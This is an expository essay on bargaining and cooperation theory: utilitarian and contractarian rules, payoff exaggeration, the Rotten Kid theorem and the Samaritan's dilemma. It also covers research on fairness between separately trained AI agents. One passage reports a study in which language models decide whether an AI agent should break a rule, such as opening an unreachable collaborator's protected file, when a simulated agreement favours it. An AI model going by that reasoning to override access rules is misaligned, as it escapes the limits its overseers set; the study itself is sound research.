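Exaggeration also works in the prisoner's dilemma with a punishment payoff of 60, where the joint-payoff maximiser was safe because it answered defection with defection. If the partner convincingly claims that its temptation payoff is 130 instead of 100, the agent expects a total of 130 from cooperating with a defector and 120 from defecting. It therefore cooperates and gets 0 instead of the 70 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the true total drops from 140 to 100.

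One answer is to give more weight to what people do than to what they say. Harsanyi's example is a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. At those odds, winning must matter at least 1,000 times as much to him as losing $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the price. Perhaps he badly needs a car and the money would cover the deposit. A partner who has taken risks to get something has given better evidence of how much they want it than one who only says so.

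If everyone knew that B believed such claims, people would exaggerate, so the best policy for a utilitarian is probably to ignore claims that B can't check. But some of those claims will be true. If the deal really is worth 150 to A and B refuses to believe it, A shares and the pair misses out on 20 points. The problem is smaller when the payoffs are sums of money that both players can see and the agent adds them up.

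### Would a utilitarian rule survive?

Justin Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, studied whether a population that divides resources by the utilitarian principle can keep out people who divide them differently. His players face a range of bargaining problems, each with a baseline and a set of possible divisions, and each player applies one principle to all of them. Utilitarians choose the largest total, and egalitarians choose equal gains over the baseline. Others use the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

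Bruner's test is neutral stability. Write π(s, t) for the average payoff of someone who uses principle s against someone who uses t. A principle s is neutrally stable if, for every rival t,

π(s, s) ≥ π(t, s), and, if these are equal, π(s, t) ≥ π(t, t).

A few newcomers may then coexist with the established population, but they can't outperform it. All four principles pass this test if players get the baseline whenever their principles conflict, because newcomers who disagree with everyone else then do badly.

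Bruner separates them by letting the players try to settle their disagreements. Suppose one principle gives Bob 3 units and Rob 5, and the other gives them 4 each. Neither principle gives Bob more than 4 or Rob more than 5, so the players discard every division that exceeds either limit and apply their principles again. Utilitarians, egalitarians and users of the Nash solution keep the same answer when other options disappear. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the most that each player could get, so its users change their answer and end up conceding to a partner who keeps theirs.

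Of the four solutions, only the utilitarian one is neutrally stable under this procedure whatever mixture of bargaining problems the population faces. Utilitarians can't invade an egalitarian population directly, because the two groups never agree and so get the baseline. But Kalai–Smorodinsky players can sometimes invade an egalitarian population, since they give way to egalitarians and may do better among themselves. Utilitarians can then invade, because Kalai–Smorodinsky players give way to them too.

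Unlike the joint-payoff maximiser, Bruner's utilitarians would rather take the baseline than accept a division other than their own, even when accepting would raise the total. In the running example, such a player would insist on 70 points each and refuse the (120, 10) deal, but it would agree to (150, 10). B behaves the same way when it chooses the best policy, so the model does not support maximising the total one act at a time.

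Bruner reached a similar conclusion about the agents David Gauthier recommends, who use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with one another and look after their own interests with anybody else. Utilitarians who insist on their own solution can invade a population of these agents, because the agents give way to avoid the baseline. The case for utilitarians who are willing to adapt is more tentative and relies on a related model, in which players who learn from experience settle on the Nash solution. In Bruner's example, utilitarian newcomers then average 2 units against Gauthier's agents, who average 1.91 among themselves.

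Bruner describes the work as exploratory and says that other ways of settling disagreements might give different results. The model also assumes that each player is equally likely to be A or B. Such a player averages 80 points from the (150, 10) deal and 70 from sharing, so even a self-interested player would want everyone to accept the deal. But a player who is always B gets 10 points from the deal instead of 70. Bruner grants that the assumption isn't always reasonable, since the people who favour utilitarian arrangements may be the ones with the bargaining advantage.

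## The contractarian answer: act only on terms both could accept

A contractarian judges an outcome by whether everyone involved could have agreed to it. B therefore refuses the (120, 10) deal, which would leave B below the baseline.

A deal can benefit both players and still give one of them almost everything, so a gain over the baseline isn't enough to make terms fair. Contractarians also ask what terms a fair bargain would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides a social contract theory into an account of the initial situation and an account of the people who make the contract. In a two-player game, the baseline describes the initial situation.

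In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, Gauthier (1979) assumes that each person wants only to satisfy their own preferences. He rejects the idea that reason requires us to weigh everyone's preferences equally, because he thinks every defence of it relies on a moral assumption. Harsanyi's utilitarian treats A and B equally from the start, whereas Gauthier wants to show that two people who care only about themselves would still settle on fair terms.

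### Two rules for dividing the gains

Suppose A's deal gives B 35 points instead of 10. Both players now do better if B accepts than if B refuses, since a refusal still gives them 30 each. The total is 155 if A presses and B accepts, and 140 if A shares, so a utilitarian prefers the deal.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains,

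(A's payoff − A's baseline) × (B's payoff − B's baseline).

Nash's rule applies only to outcomes that leave neither player below the baseline, since two losses would also multiply to a positive number. Sharing gives each player a gain of 40, for a product of 1,600. The deal gives A a gain of 90 and B a gain of 5, for a product of only 450, so the rule favours sharing.

Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, starts from the most that each player could claim without pushing the other below the baseline. Here A could claim 120 points and B could claim 70. A player's relative concession is the fraction of their possible gain that they give up,

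(largest claim − payoff) / (largest claim − baseline).

Gauthier picks the outcome in which the largest concession any player makes is as small as possible. The figures below assume that the players can't use a lottery to decide between sharing and the deal.

| Outcome | Gains (A, B) | Product of gains | A's concession | B's concession | Larger concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 40, 40 | 1,600 | 5/9 | 0 | 5/9 |
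| Press, then Accept | 90, 5 | 450 | 0 | 7/8 | 7/8 |

Both rules pick (70, 70). Gauthier defends his rule by arguing that no agreement is possible unless somebody concedes at least 5/9. If conceding that much were irrational for one person, it would be irrational for anybody, and rational people would never agree. But they all gain from agreeing, so conceding that much must be rational, and conceding more than necessary can't be. The weak point is the step from "somebody must concede this much" to "I should". Gauthier justifies it by saying that the same policy is rational for everyone, but in this game A makes the whole concession.

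Gauthier also defends the rule as fair. A player's relative advantage is the fraction of their possible gain that they actually get, which equals one minus their concession. The deal leaves B with an eighth of its possible gain, when both players could get at least four ninths. On his account, A would then be profiting at B's expense.

Nash's and Gauthier's rules always select the same outcome when there are only two candidates and each player prefers a different one. With more candidates, the rules can select different outcomes. *Hypothetical Bargaining and Equilibrium Refinement in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas, 2016) describes a game in which two players can agree on payoffs of (10, 2), (4, 4) or (2, 10), and get 1 each if they fall back on their safest choices. The product of gains is 9 in all three cases, so Nash's rule ranks them equally. Radzvilas argues that self-interested bargainers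 would still care which one they got. A player offered 2 could threaten to walk away, since they would lose only 1 point and the other player would lose 9, so he expects them to settle on (4, 4). Gauthier's rule also selects (4, 4). If the 10 in the first pair became 11, Nash's rule would select (11, 2) and Gauthier's would still select (4, 4).

Neither rule requires anyone to compare A's points with B's. If each of A's points were worth three times as much, both products in the table would triple and A's concessions would stay the same. This also makes it harder for A to profit by exaggerating what the deal is worth. A utilitarian B who knows that the deal gives B 35 points accepts whenever it believes that A gets more than 105. Under either bargaining rule, A would have to claim more than 350.

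### Virtual bargaining

People in a one-shot game often cannot negotiate. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, suggest that the players work out what they would agree to if they could, and then each do their part. In their theory, the players first discard every agreement that one of them could exploit by departing from it to gain at the other's expense. They then choose the best of the remaining agreements, which Misyak and Chater provisionally take to be the one with the largest product of gains.

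An agreement in the running example has to cover both A's move and B's planned reply. With the original (120, 10) deal, an agreement in which A presses and B accepts fails the first step, because B could refuse and gain 20 points while A lost 90. An agreement in which A shares but B would accept if pressed also fails, because A could press and take 120. If A shares and B would refuse if pressed, neither can gain at the other's expense, so the agreement to share has to include B's plan to refuse.

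With the (120, 35) deal, pressing and accepting also passes the first step, because B would now lose 5 points by refusing. Virtual bargainers still choose sharing backed by a plan to refuse, since its product of gains is 1,600.

Misyak and Chater illustrate this kind of costly deterrent with their Boobytrap game, a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 10. Players have a third action, setting a boobytrap, which has the same effect as cooperating except that it costs the player 1 point and gives a partner who defects −100. Standard game theory predicts that nobody sets boobytraps, because cooperating always earns 1 point more, and that both players therefore defect and get 20 each. If both set boobytraps, they get 29 each and neither can exploit the other. Either could gain a point by cooperating instead, but this wouldn't hurt the partner.

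They can do even better by setting boobytraps only some of the time. If a player cooperates with probability p and otherwise sets a boobytrap, a partner who defects expects 40p − 100(1 − p) points. When p is below 13/14, this is less than the 30 points from cooperating, so setting a boobytrap slightly more than one time in 14 is enough to deter defection. In a small experiment with 18 students, Misyak and Chater found that 92.5 per cent of choices were defections in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, compared with 8.9 per cent in the full Boobytrap game.

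B is in a harder position than someone who sets a boobytrap. The boobytrap is already in place when the partner defects, but B still has to choose to give up its 5 points after A has pressed and the threat has failed.

Virtual bargaining doesn't support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Either player could break an agreement to cooperate and gain at the other's expense, so the agreement fails the first step and mutual defection is the best bargain left. Misyak and Chater accept that their theory doesn't directly explain why people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Gauthier disagrees about what is rational here, because he thinks it is rational to keep any agreement that it was rational to make.

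### Measuring mutual advantage

Team reasoners can also adopt a contractarian goal. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, turn Sugden's idea of mutual advantage into a formula. A player's individual advantage is

(payoff − reference point) / (best payoff in the game − reference point),

and the mutual advantage of an outcome is the smaller of the two players' figures. The team aims for the outcome with the most mutual advantage, provided that each player gets at least their maximin payoff, which is the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the other does.

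With the (120, 35) deal and a reference point of 30 for each player, sharing gives A 44 per cent of its possible gain and B 100 per cent, so the mutual advantage is 44 per cent. Accepting gives A 100 per cent and B 12.5 per cent, so the mutual advantage is 12.5 per cent. Each mutual advantage is one minus the larger concession in the table, so the team also chooses sharing.

Karpus and Radzvilas designed the measure partly to stop teams from sacrificing their members, which happens when a team maximises the total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with temptations of 5 and 3. If the reference point is the payoff of 1 that each player gets from mutual defection, mutual cooperation gives the first player 25 per cent of their possible gain and the second player 50 per cent. The outcome with the largest total leaves the second player below the reference point, so the team cooperates instead.

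The result depends on the reference point, and Karpus and Radzvilas discuss three candidates. One is the worst payoff the player could get anywhere in the game. Another is the worst payoff among outcomes that self-interested players could reach by making a best reply to some reasonable belief about each other. If A and B choose their policies in advance, both reference points are 30 for each player in the (120, 35) version.

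The third candidate is the maximin payoff. A can guarantee itself 70 points by sharing, and B can guarantee itself 35 by planning to accept. Relative to (70, 35), A gains nothing from sharing and B gains nothing from accepting. Both outcomes therefore have a mutual advantage of zero, and the measure doesn't rank one above the other.

### The baseline problem

Suppose A has already pressed with the (120, 35) deal. B gets 35 points by accepting or 30 by refusing, and A gets 120 or 30, so both do better if B accepts. A contractarian who considers only the remaining choices therefore accepts. If A knows this, A presses, and B ends up with 35 points instead of 70. To justify refusing, B has to judge the deal against everything the players could have agreed to before A moved, including sharing.

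Like utilitarians, contractarians must therefore choose whether to assess acts or policies. The table shows B's payoff under each approach, followed by the total payoff, assuming A is a strategic partner and knows how B chooses.

| How B chooses | (120, 10) deal | (120, 35) deal | (150, 10) deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the joint payoff | 10 of 130 | 35 of 155 | 10 of 160 |
| Self-interested | 70 of 140 | 35 of 155 | 70 of 140 |
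| Contractarian, judging after Press | 70 of 140 | 35 of 155 | 70 of 140 |
| Contractarian, judging the whole game | 70 of 140 | 70 of 140 | 70 of 140 |

A contractarian who judges after Press does exactly as well as a self-interested player. A always gains from these deals, so this contractarian accepts whenever B gets more than 30, as a self-interested player would. The joint-payoff maximiser has no private loss in the middle column, because a self-interested player would also get 35. Only a contractarian who judges the whole game gets 70 there, and only if A believes that B would give up 5 points to refuse.

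*Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) explains Gauthier's distinction between broad and narrow compliance. Broadly compliant people cooperate whenever they gain anything over what they would get without cooperation, while narrowly compliant people cooperate only on terms that are nearly fair and leave little more to be gained. Others can exploit someone they know to be broadly compliant by offering barely more than that baseline, so Gauthier recommends narrow compliance. B is broadly compliant if it accepts 35 points because 35 is more than 30.

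Judging the whole game still requires a baseline. In 1979 Gauthier took it to be what people get if they don't agree and each makes the best reply to what they expect the others to do. In the (120, 35) version, a self-interested B accepts, so by backward induction A presses and the baseline is (120, 35) itself. Sharing would leave A 50 points below the baseline, so the players have nothing to bargain about and B can't complain of unfair terms.

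Gauthier thought that questions of distributive justice arise only when self-interested behaviour leaves everyone worse off than they need to be. His example is factories that pollute one another's air because no factory saves money by stopping on its own. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, but the running example does not. The case for refusing the (120, 35) deal therefore depends on the assumption that the right starting point is the outcome without a deal, where each player earns what they can separately.

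### Giving up larger totals

Utilitarians object that contractarians waste opportunities. A contractarian B refuses the (150, 10) deal, so the pair misses out on 20 points. The loss is larger if A presses anyway, perhaps by mistake, because B's refusal then leaves them with a total of 60 instead of 160.

Contractarians can reply that they would take the larger total if A could compensate B. A could keep 80 of the 150 points and pay B 70, leaving both with 80. Gauthier's factories need similar payments, because an agreement to stop polluting may save money overall but raise costs for some of them. Those that gain most have to pay the others enough to make the agreement worthwhile for them. Misyak and Chater likewise note that players who could redistribute their winnings, and trusted each other to do so, would always aim for the largest total.

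This reply is less useful in a one-shot game, since A has no reason to pay once B has accepted. A would have to pay in advance or sign an agreement that a third party could enforce. Without such a payment, Misyak and Chater expect bargainers to turn down a larger total if the division is too uneven. In their example, the players choose between (10, 1) and (5, 5), and the second player would never agree to (10, 1) even though its total is larger.

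Players who are equally likely to be A or B would agree to the (150, 10) deal in advance, so a contractarian gives up the extra 20 points only when B already knows that it is B and A can't compensate B. Utilitarians will still count this as a loss, but contractarians object that B would have to give up 60 points to produce the extra 20 and would get nothing in return.

### Weak parties get weak terms

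A fair division of the gains can still be very unequal if one player starts from a much stronger position. Suppose A can earn 65 points without B, instead of 30, and the deal is again (120, 35). Sharing now gives A a gain of only 5, so its product of gains is 200. The deal gives A a gain of 55 and B a gain of 5, so its product is 275. Nash's rule now favours the deal, and so does Gauthier's, because sharing would require a concession of 10/11 from A. B has the same options as before but gets 35 points less than it would from sharing, because A's alternatives have improved. This gives A a reason to exaggerate its alternatives. If A can really earn only 30 without B, it can still get the deal by persuading B that it can earn more than about 63.

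Gauthier presents a harsher case himself. A prosperous people, the Purples, discover an island of desperately poor Greens. The Greens cannot reach the Purples, but the Purples can reach the Greens and could wipe them out without risking serious retaliation. One Purple party, the Utilitarians, wants to give up the Purples' comfortable way of life to raise the average level of well-being. Another wants to trade, taking each side's present condition as the baseline. A third thinks it best to leave the Greens alone. The Hobbists point out that, without an agreement, the Purples' best move is to kill the Greens and take their resources. If that is the baseline, the Purples have nothing to gain from an agreement, and justice does not apply.

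Gauthier considers the Utilitarians' demands excessive but also rejects the Hobbists' conclusion. He admits that he can't answer the Hobbists without a limit on how people may arrive at the baseline, and that his theory of rational bargaining doesn't provide one. He suggests something like the philosopher Robert Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso, which forbids people from acquiring things in ways that make others worse off. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* examines a related question, whether the social inequalities that his bargainers have to take as fixed are acceptable.

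The proviso would protect B from a partner who first damaged B's alternatives and then offered a deal. It seems to do less for a player who starts out poor. In the example where A earns 65 points without B, A has not made B worse off, but B still gets 35 under the bargaining rules.

### When fair-minded players disagree

Contractarian players can also fail to cooperate because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose A is a sincere utilitarian who presses for the (120, 35) deal because it has the larger total. B applies Nash's rule to the whole game and refuses. They end up with 30 points each, although neither was trying to take advantage of the other and both would have got more if they had followed the same rule, whichever of the two it was.

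*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in AI systems that different developers train separately. It represents a principle of fairness as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the whole group. Examples are the sum of payoffs, the lower of the two payoffs, and the product of gains. Normative disagreement occurs when agents have been trained on incompatible welfare functions.

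A prisoner's dilemma usually has one obvious cooperative outcome, so the problem of choosing between cooperative outcomes doesn't arise. It doesn't have to arise in a symmetric game either, since two players who prefer different outcomes can toss a coin, which is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. In asymmetric games, welfare functions rule out some bad outcomes but may leave several reasonable ones. For example, no impartial welfare function ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10). But if the choice is between (4, 1) and (2, 2), maximising the sum selects the first, maximising the lower payoff selects the second, and maximising the product of gains over zero selects a coin toss between them.

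Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four repeated games. The first two were versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which agents move around a grid collecting coins and can gain by taking each other's. In the third, an asymmetric game, players get nothing unless they choose the same option. The fourth was a new version of the Coin Game. The total payoff in this version is largest when the agents always collect certain coins together, but one agent benefits more from this than the other. A fairer solution lets the other agent sometimes collect coins alone.

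One of the training methods teaches the agent a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a second policy for punishing a partner who departs from the first. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, their scores dropped slightly when they used the same welfare function and sharply when they used different ones. In the new Coin Game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

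The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seemed to be following a different welfare function, the agent chose again from its own set, and it punished only behaviour that a different welfare function couldn't explain. In the asymmetric matching game, the agents now failed to coordinate only when they had no welfare function in common. In both asymmetric games, results improved considerably even when only one agent was flexible.

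However, flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit. An agent that accepts both the largest total and a more equal division will always end up with the more equal division if its partner accepts nothing else, so stubborn agents get their preferred terms from flexible ones. A flexible agent could pick its own favourite more often, but it would then more often fail to cooperate with partners who dislike that choice. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents must trade off avoiding exploitation against cooperating reliably with many kinds of partner. They argue for this from how the agents choose and don't prove it as a general theorem.

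The trade-off also appears in the (120, 35) version of the running example. Suppose a fraction q of the partners B meets are stubborn utilitarians who always press, and the rest are strategic and share if they expect a refusal. If B insists on equal shares, it gets 30 points from the stubborn partners and 70 from the others, an average of 70 − 40q. If B is flexible, every partner presses and B gets 35. Insisting is better for B unless more than 7/8 of its partners are stubborn. B's relative concession is also 7/8, so it can be read as the highest risk of breakdown that B should take to avoid accepting the deal. The average total is 140 − 80q if B insists and 155 if it is flexible, so a utilitarian would recommend flexibility whatever the value of q.

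This exploitation is milder than what a joint-payoff maximiser faces, because a flexible agent gives in only to terms it already regards as reasonable and can exclude from its set any welfare function that would push it below the baseline. The experiments made the agents' task easier than it might be in practice. Each agent knew its partner's payoffs, and the games were repeated, so it had time to notice a disagreement and change course. In a one-shot game, B sees a single move and can't tell whether A is a sincere utilitarian or a strategic partner.

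### Contractualism for AI systems

Some researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, want AI systems to reason this way. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system should act on the agreement that the people affected would reach if they were rational, or on the best approximation it can work out with limited resources. The contracts here are agreements that self-interested agents join freely because each expects to do better than with their best alternative, although philosophers often use "contractualism" for theories about what people could justify to one another.

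Their main reason is that AI systems will have to act among people and other AI agents whose goals and values conflict. Principles that everyone could endorse would prevent one party from imposing its values on the rest. They might also show how far an assistant should follow its user's wishes when this would affect other people. Many human rules roughly summarise what people would agree to, so a system that understood the agreement could tell when a rule no longer served its purpose. For example, if all the neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, there is little point in enforcing the town's noise limit.

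In the formal version, the ideal arrangement maximises the product of gains for everyone affected,

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ,

where Δuᵢ is what person i gains over a baseline without cooperation. Working this out is usually too costly, so the system chooses a method of deciding, and picks the one with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using it. It might consult the people concerned, simulate a negotiation between them, ask what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, or simply apply an existing rule.

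Levine and colleagues tested this by giving four language models 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide what to do. In one, an agent considers opening a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom it can't reach. In half the cases, following the usual rule gave the same answer as simulating a negotiation. In the other half, everyone would benefit from breaking the rule. Models told to follow rules used little computation but often got the cases in the second half wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but produced the most text. Models told to choose a method first were usually right and used an amount of computation between the other two.

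The researchers wrote the answer key themselves and took the contractualist answer to be correct. The results therefore show that models can reason like this when asked, but not that the answers are morally right. The cases also didn't include a partner who could predict the models' choices and plan around them.

Such a partner might take advantage of the less demanding methods. One method sets in advance how much each person's welfare counts and then maximises the weighted total. Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. In the running example, an agent using equal weights maximises the joint payoff and so accepts the (120, 10) deal, which it would refuse if it simulated a negotiation instead. In the experiment, the prompt told models to choose their method by how unusual the situation was and how much was at stake, so a strategic partner would have good reason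 to make a lopsided offer look routine.

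## When a partner's foresight helps the cooperative agent and when it hurts

So far, the agent has usually scored lower when its partner knew that it maximises the joint payoff, although this knowledge helped the agent in the prisoner's dilemma with a punishment payoff of 60. Economists have found both effects in one-shot games between an altruist and a selfish partner. Two of their best-known results seem to conflict, since the altruist should move last according to the Rotten Kid theorem but first according to the Samaritan's dilemma.

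### The Rotten Kid theorem

Suppose a selfish partner chooses between two projects. The first earns 50 points for the partner and 30 for the agent, and the second earns 20 for the partner and 80 for the agent. If both players keep what they earn, the partner picks the first project. But if all the points go to the agent, who then divides them equally, the first project leaves the partner with 40 points and the second leaves it with 50. The partner now picks the second project, which has the larger total, and the agent gets 50 points instead of 30.

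Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, applied this reasoning to families. In his model, the head of the family cares enough about the other members to give money to all of them. Suppose a selfish child can do something that costs the child b and earns a sibling c. If c is larger than b, the family is richer. The head wants every member to share in the gain, so the head gives the child extra money that more than makes up for losing b. Even a "rotten kid" therefore does whatever raises the family's total income. Becker thought the same was true of a donor and the recipients of the donor's charity.

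Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, sets out the proof as a two-stage game. The children choose their actions, which determine the family's total income m, and the head then divides m. If each child's share rises with m and each child cares only about money, each does best by making m as large as possible. In the example with two projects, the partner's share is m/2.

The agent must divide the money after the partner has acted. Becker didn't discuss the order of moves, but *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with noticing that it matters. Hirshleifer's example was King Lear, who gives his kingdom to his daughters and then depends on their gratitude. If the agent gives the partner 30 points before the partner chooses a project, the partner compares 80 points with 50 and picks the project with the smaller total.

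The agent must also be able to adjust the partner's share in every case. If the agent can give points but not take them, the partner keeps 50 points from the first project. From the second, the partner earns 20 and receives 30, also 50 in total, so it no longer has a reason to prefer the project with the larger joint payoff. Bergstrom avoids this problem by assuming that the head is rich enough to give something to every child whatever they do.

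Maximising the total number of points isn't enough to produce this result, because it doesn't determine how the agent divides them. An agent that kept everything, or paid the partner a fixed sum, would give the partner no reason to enlarge the total. An agent that maximises total utility has a reason to share if money matters less to people the more they have, and it divides the total equally when both players value money in the same way.

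### When the partner can change what a gift is worth

The theorem can fail when the partner cares about something besides money, but it holds in the following example. Suppose the agent earns 80 points, and the partner can earn 20 by working or nothing by staying idle. Idleness is worth 12 points to the partner, however much money it has. The agent equalises their payoffs and counts leisure as part of the partner's payoff. If the partner works, each player gets 50. If it stays idle, each gets 46, because the total is 80 points in money and 12 in leisure. The partner's 46 consists of its 12 points of leisure and 34 in money from the agent. The partner therefore works. It would stay idle only if leisure were worth more to it than the 20 points it could earn, in which case idleness would also be better for the pair.

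Now suppose each player's utility is the natural logarithm of its money, and idleness adds 0.3 to the partner's utility. The agent, which maximises the sum of the two utilities, still splits the money equally because the extra 0.3 doesn't change the best way to divide it. The partner's utility is ln 50, or 3.91, if it works and ln 40 + 0.3, or 3.99, if it doesn't. It stays idle because it enjoys all of the leisure but bears only half of the lost income. The sum of utilities is then 7.68, but would have been 7.82 if the partner had worked.

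Bergstrom's earlier article, *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), identifies the utility functions for which the theorem holds. Each child's utility must have the form

A(a) × xᵢ + Bᵢ(a),

where xᵢ is the money child i spends and a lists what everyone in the family does. The actions may change how much a point is worth, but A must be the same for everyone. The version in which leisure is worth 12 points fits this formula, with A equal to 1. The logarithmic version doesn't. If we rewrite it without the logarithm, idleness multiplies the value of the partner's money by about 1.35 and leaves the agent's unchanged.

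Dijkstra extends the result to altruists who help in ways other than handing out money. The partner must not be able to manipulate how much of its own payoff the altruist gives up to raise the partner's by one unit, which Dijkstra calls the price of the partner's payoff. A partner who can lower this price will do so to get more help, even if the total payoff shrinks. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) relaxes this condition by allowing children some influence over the price, provided that the head helps the other children more when one child's price rises.

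Becker describes another difficulty, which arises when the giver cares about particular purchases rather than the recipient's general welfare. If parents give their child money that can be spent only on education, and the child would have paid for some education anyway, the child can cut its own spending on education and use the savings for something else. In Becker's example, education takes up 20 per cent of the child's resources, and the child's spending on it grows twice as fast as those resources. Each dollar from the parents then reduces the child's own spending on education by 60 cents. Becker cites a study of American higher education in 1966–67, which found that private spending fell by at least 75 cents for every dollar of public spending.

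### The Samaritan's dilemma

In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), Buchanan considers a helper whose compassion recipients can exploit. The Samaritan decides whether to help, and the recipient, whom Buchanan calls a parasite, decides whether to work. In Dijkstra's version, a recipient who moves first works less than the Samaritan would like, because a needier recipient receives a larger gift. The Samaritan could avoid this by fixing the gift beforehand.

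The same thing can happen with saving. Suppose a recipient has 12 points, consumes some of them and saves the rest. A helper with 18 points then gives the recipient enough for both to have the same amount left to consume. Utility is the natural logarithm of the amount consumed each time. The recipient consumes twice and the helper once, so at the joint optimum the recipient consumes 10 points at first and each of them consumes 10 later.

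If the recipient consumes c points first, it gets (30 − c)/2 later. Each extra point it consumes now reduces what it gets later by only half a point, and the helper loses the other half. The recipient would like to consume 15 points, but it has only 12 and can't borrow, so it consumes all 12. The helper then gives it 9 of the remaining 18. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Recipient consumes first | Recipient consumes later | Helper consumes | Sum of utilities |
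|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper gives nothing | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6.47 |
| Helper equalises at the end | 12 | 9 | 9 | 6.88 |
| Helper gives 8 at the start and nothing later | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.91 |
| Helper gives 8 at the start and still equalises at the end | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.74 |

The helper loses only 1 point to the recipient's planning, since it would have given 8 points anyway. The points still add up to 30, so the harm is that consumption is spread slightly less well. The sum of utilities is well above what it would be if the helper gave nothing. But the recipient gains from this planning, so the helper can't rely on goodwill to stop it.

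An early gift of 8 points brings the recipient's total to 20. The recipient divides this evenly between the two periods, which produces the joint optimum, but only if it believes no more points are coming. If the helper can't resist giving more at the end, the early gift makes the outcome worse, because the recipient can then consume the 15 points it originally wanted. The helper gives away 10.5 points in total instead of 9.

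*The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) extends Becker's model from one period to two and finds that children may consume too much early on because this increases what their parents give them later. *Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) studies pairs who may care about each other, including individuals, parts of an organisation, and a social bureau and its client. It also finds that one can free-ride on the other's concern.

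In both the Rotten Kid theorem and the Samaritan's dilemma, the selfish player can move first and the altruist can respond by sharing. But the head of the family in Becker's theorem divides everything the child's action produces, whereas the helper in the Samaritan's dilemma can't divide what the recipient has already consumed.

Dijkstra also works out when an altruist should move first. Moving first lets the altruist reach the outcome it likes best, whatever the details of its preferences, only if the selfish player's action has no overall effect on anyone else's payoff. This is true of saving once the helper has fixed the gift, because the recipient then bears the whole cost of consuming early. It isn't true of the two projects, where the partner's choice changes the agent's income by 50 points. Dijkstra suggests that governments likewise do best to commit to a policy in advance if private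 choices affect only the people who make them, but may do better to wait and respond if those choices affect others.

Dughera and Marciano point out in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* that Buchanan assumed nothing about why the Samaritan helps. They argue that altruism alone doesn't explain the dilemma and that the Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who doesn't reciprocate.

### Known concern as a commitment

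In many games, each player chooses how much to do, and neither can redistribute the proceeds afterwards. The economists Helmut Bester and Werner Güth asked in 1998 whether altruism could survive evolution in such a game. In their model, people act on their preferences, but the evolutionary success of those preferences depends only on the person's own payoff. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, they found that altruism is stable when each player's action benefits the other.

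Let x be the agent's level of effort and y the partner's. Their payoffs are

agent: x(m + ky − x)

partner: y(m + kx − y),

where m is positive and k is between −1 and 1. They choose at the same time, but each knows the other's preferences, so a known preference works much like a first move. A self-interested partner does best by choosing y = (m + kx)/2.

If k is positive, the partner works harder when the agent does, and economists call their actions strategic complements. If k is negative, the partner works less when the agent works more, and the actions are called strategic substitutes.

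Now suppose the agent maximises its own payoff plus a times the partner's. It is self-interested if a = 0 and a joint-payoff maximiser if a = 1. Its best choice is

x = (m + (1 + a)ky)/2.

If k is positive, concern for the partner makes the agent work harder. The partner responds by working harder too, which benefits the agent. If k is negative, the agent's effort harms the partner, so a considerate agent works less. The partner takes advantage by working more, which harms the agent.

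A small amount of concern barely changes the agent's payoff directly, because a self-interested agent has already chosen the best x for a given y. Whether concern helps the agent therefore depends on how the partner reacts. An extra unit of x changes y by k/2, and each unit of y adds kx to the agent's payoff, so the reaction adds k²x/2, which is positive whether k is positive or negative. The agent therefore gains if concern makes it work more and loses if concern makes it work less.

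Too much concern for the partner lowers the agent's own payoff even when their actions reinforce each other. The table gives the payoffs of the agent and a self-interested partner when m is 42.

| Weight the agent gives to the partner's payoff | Actions reinforce each other (k = ½) | Actions offset each other (k = −½) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-interested) | 784, 784 | 282, 282 |
| ¼ | 787, 811 | 279, 292 |
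| 1 (joint-payoff maximiser) | 756, 900 | 252, 324 |

When k is ½, an agent with a weight of ¼ earns about 3 points more than a self-interested agent, while a joint-payoff maximiser earns 28 points less. Against a self-interested partner, a joint-payoff maximiser does worse in this game than a self-interested player for every value of k except zero. The total is still higher with the joint-payoff maximiser in both columns.

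To find the weight that evolution favours, suppose everybody gives the same weight a to the other player's payoff. An extra unit of x now changes y by (1 + a)k/2. Taking this reaction into account, the agent's own payoff is largest when

m + ky − 2x + (1 + a)k²x/2 = 0.

The agent's preferences lead it to choose the x at which

m + ky − 2x + aky = 0.

Since x and y are equal when both players have the same preferences, the two conditions agree if a = (1 + a)k/2, which gives

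a = k/(2 − k).

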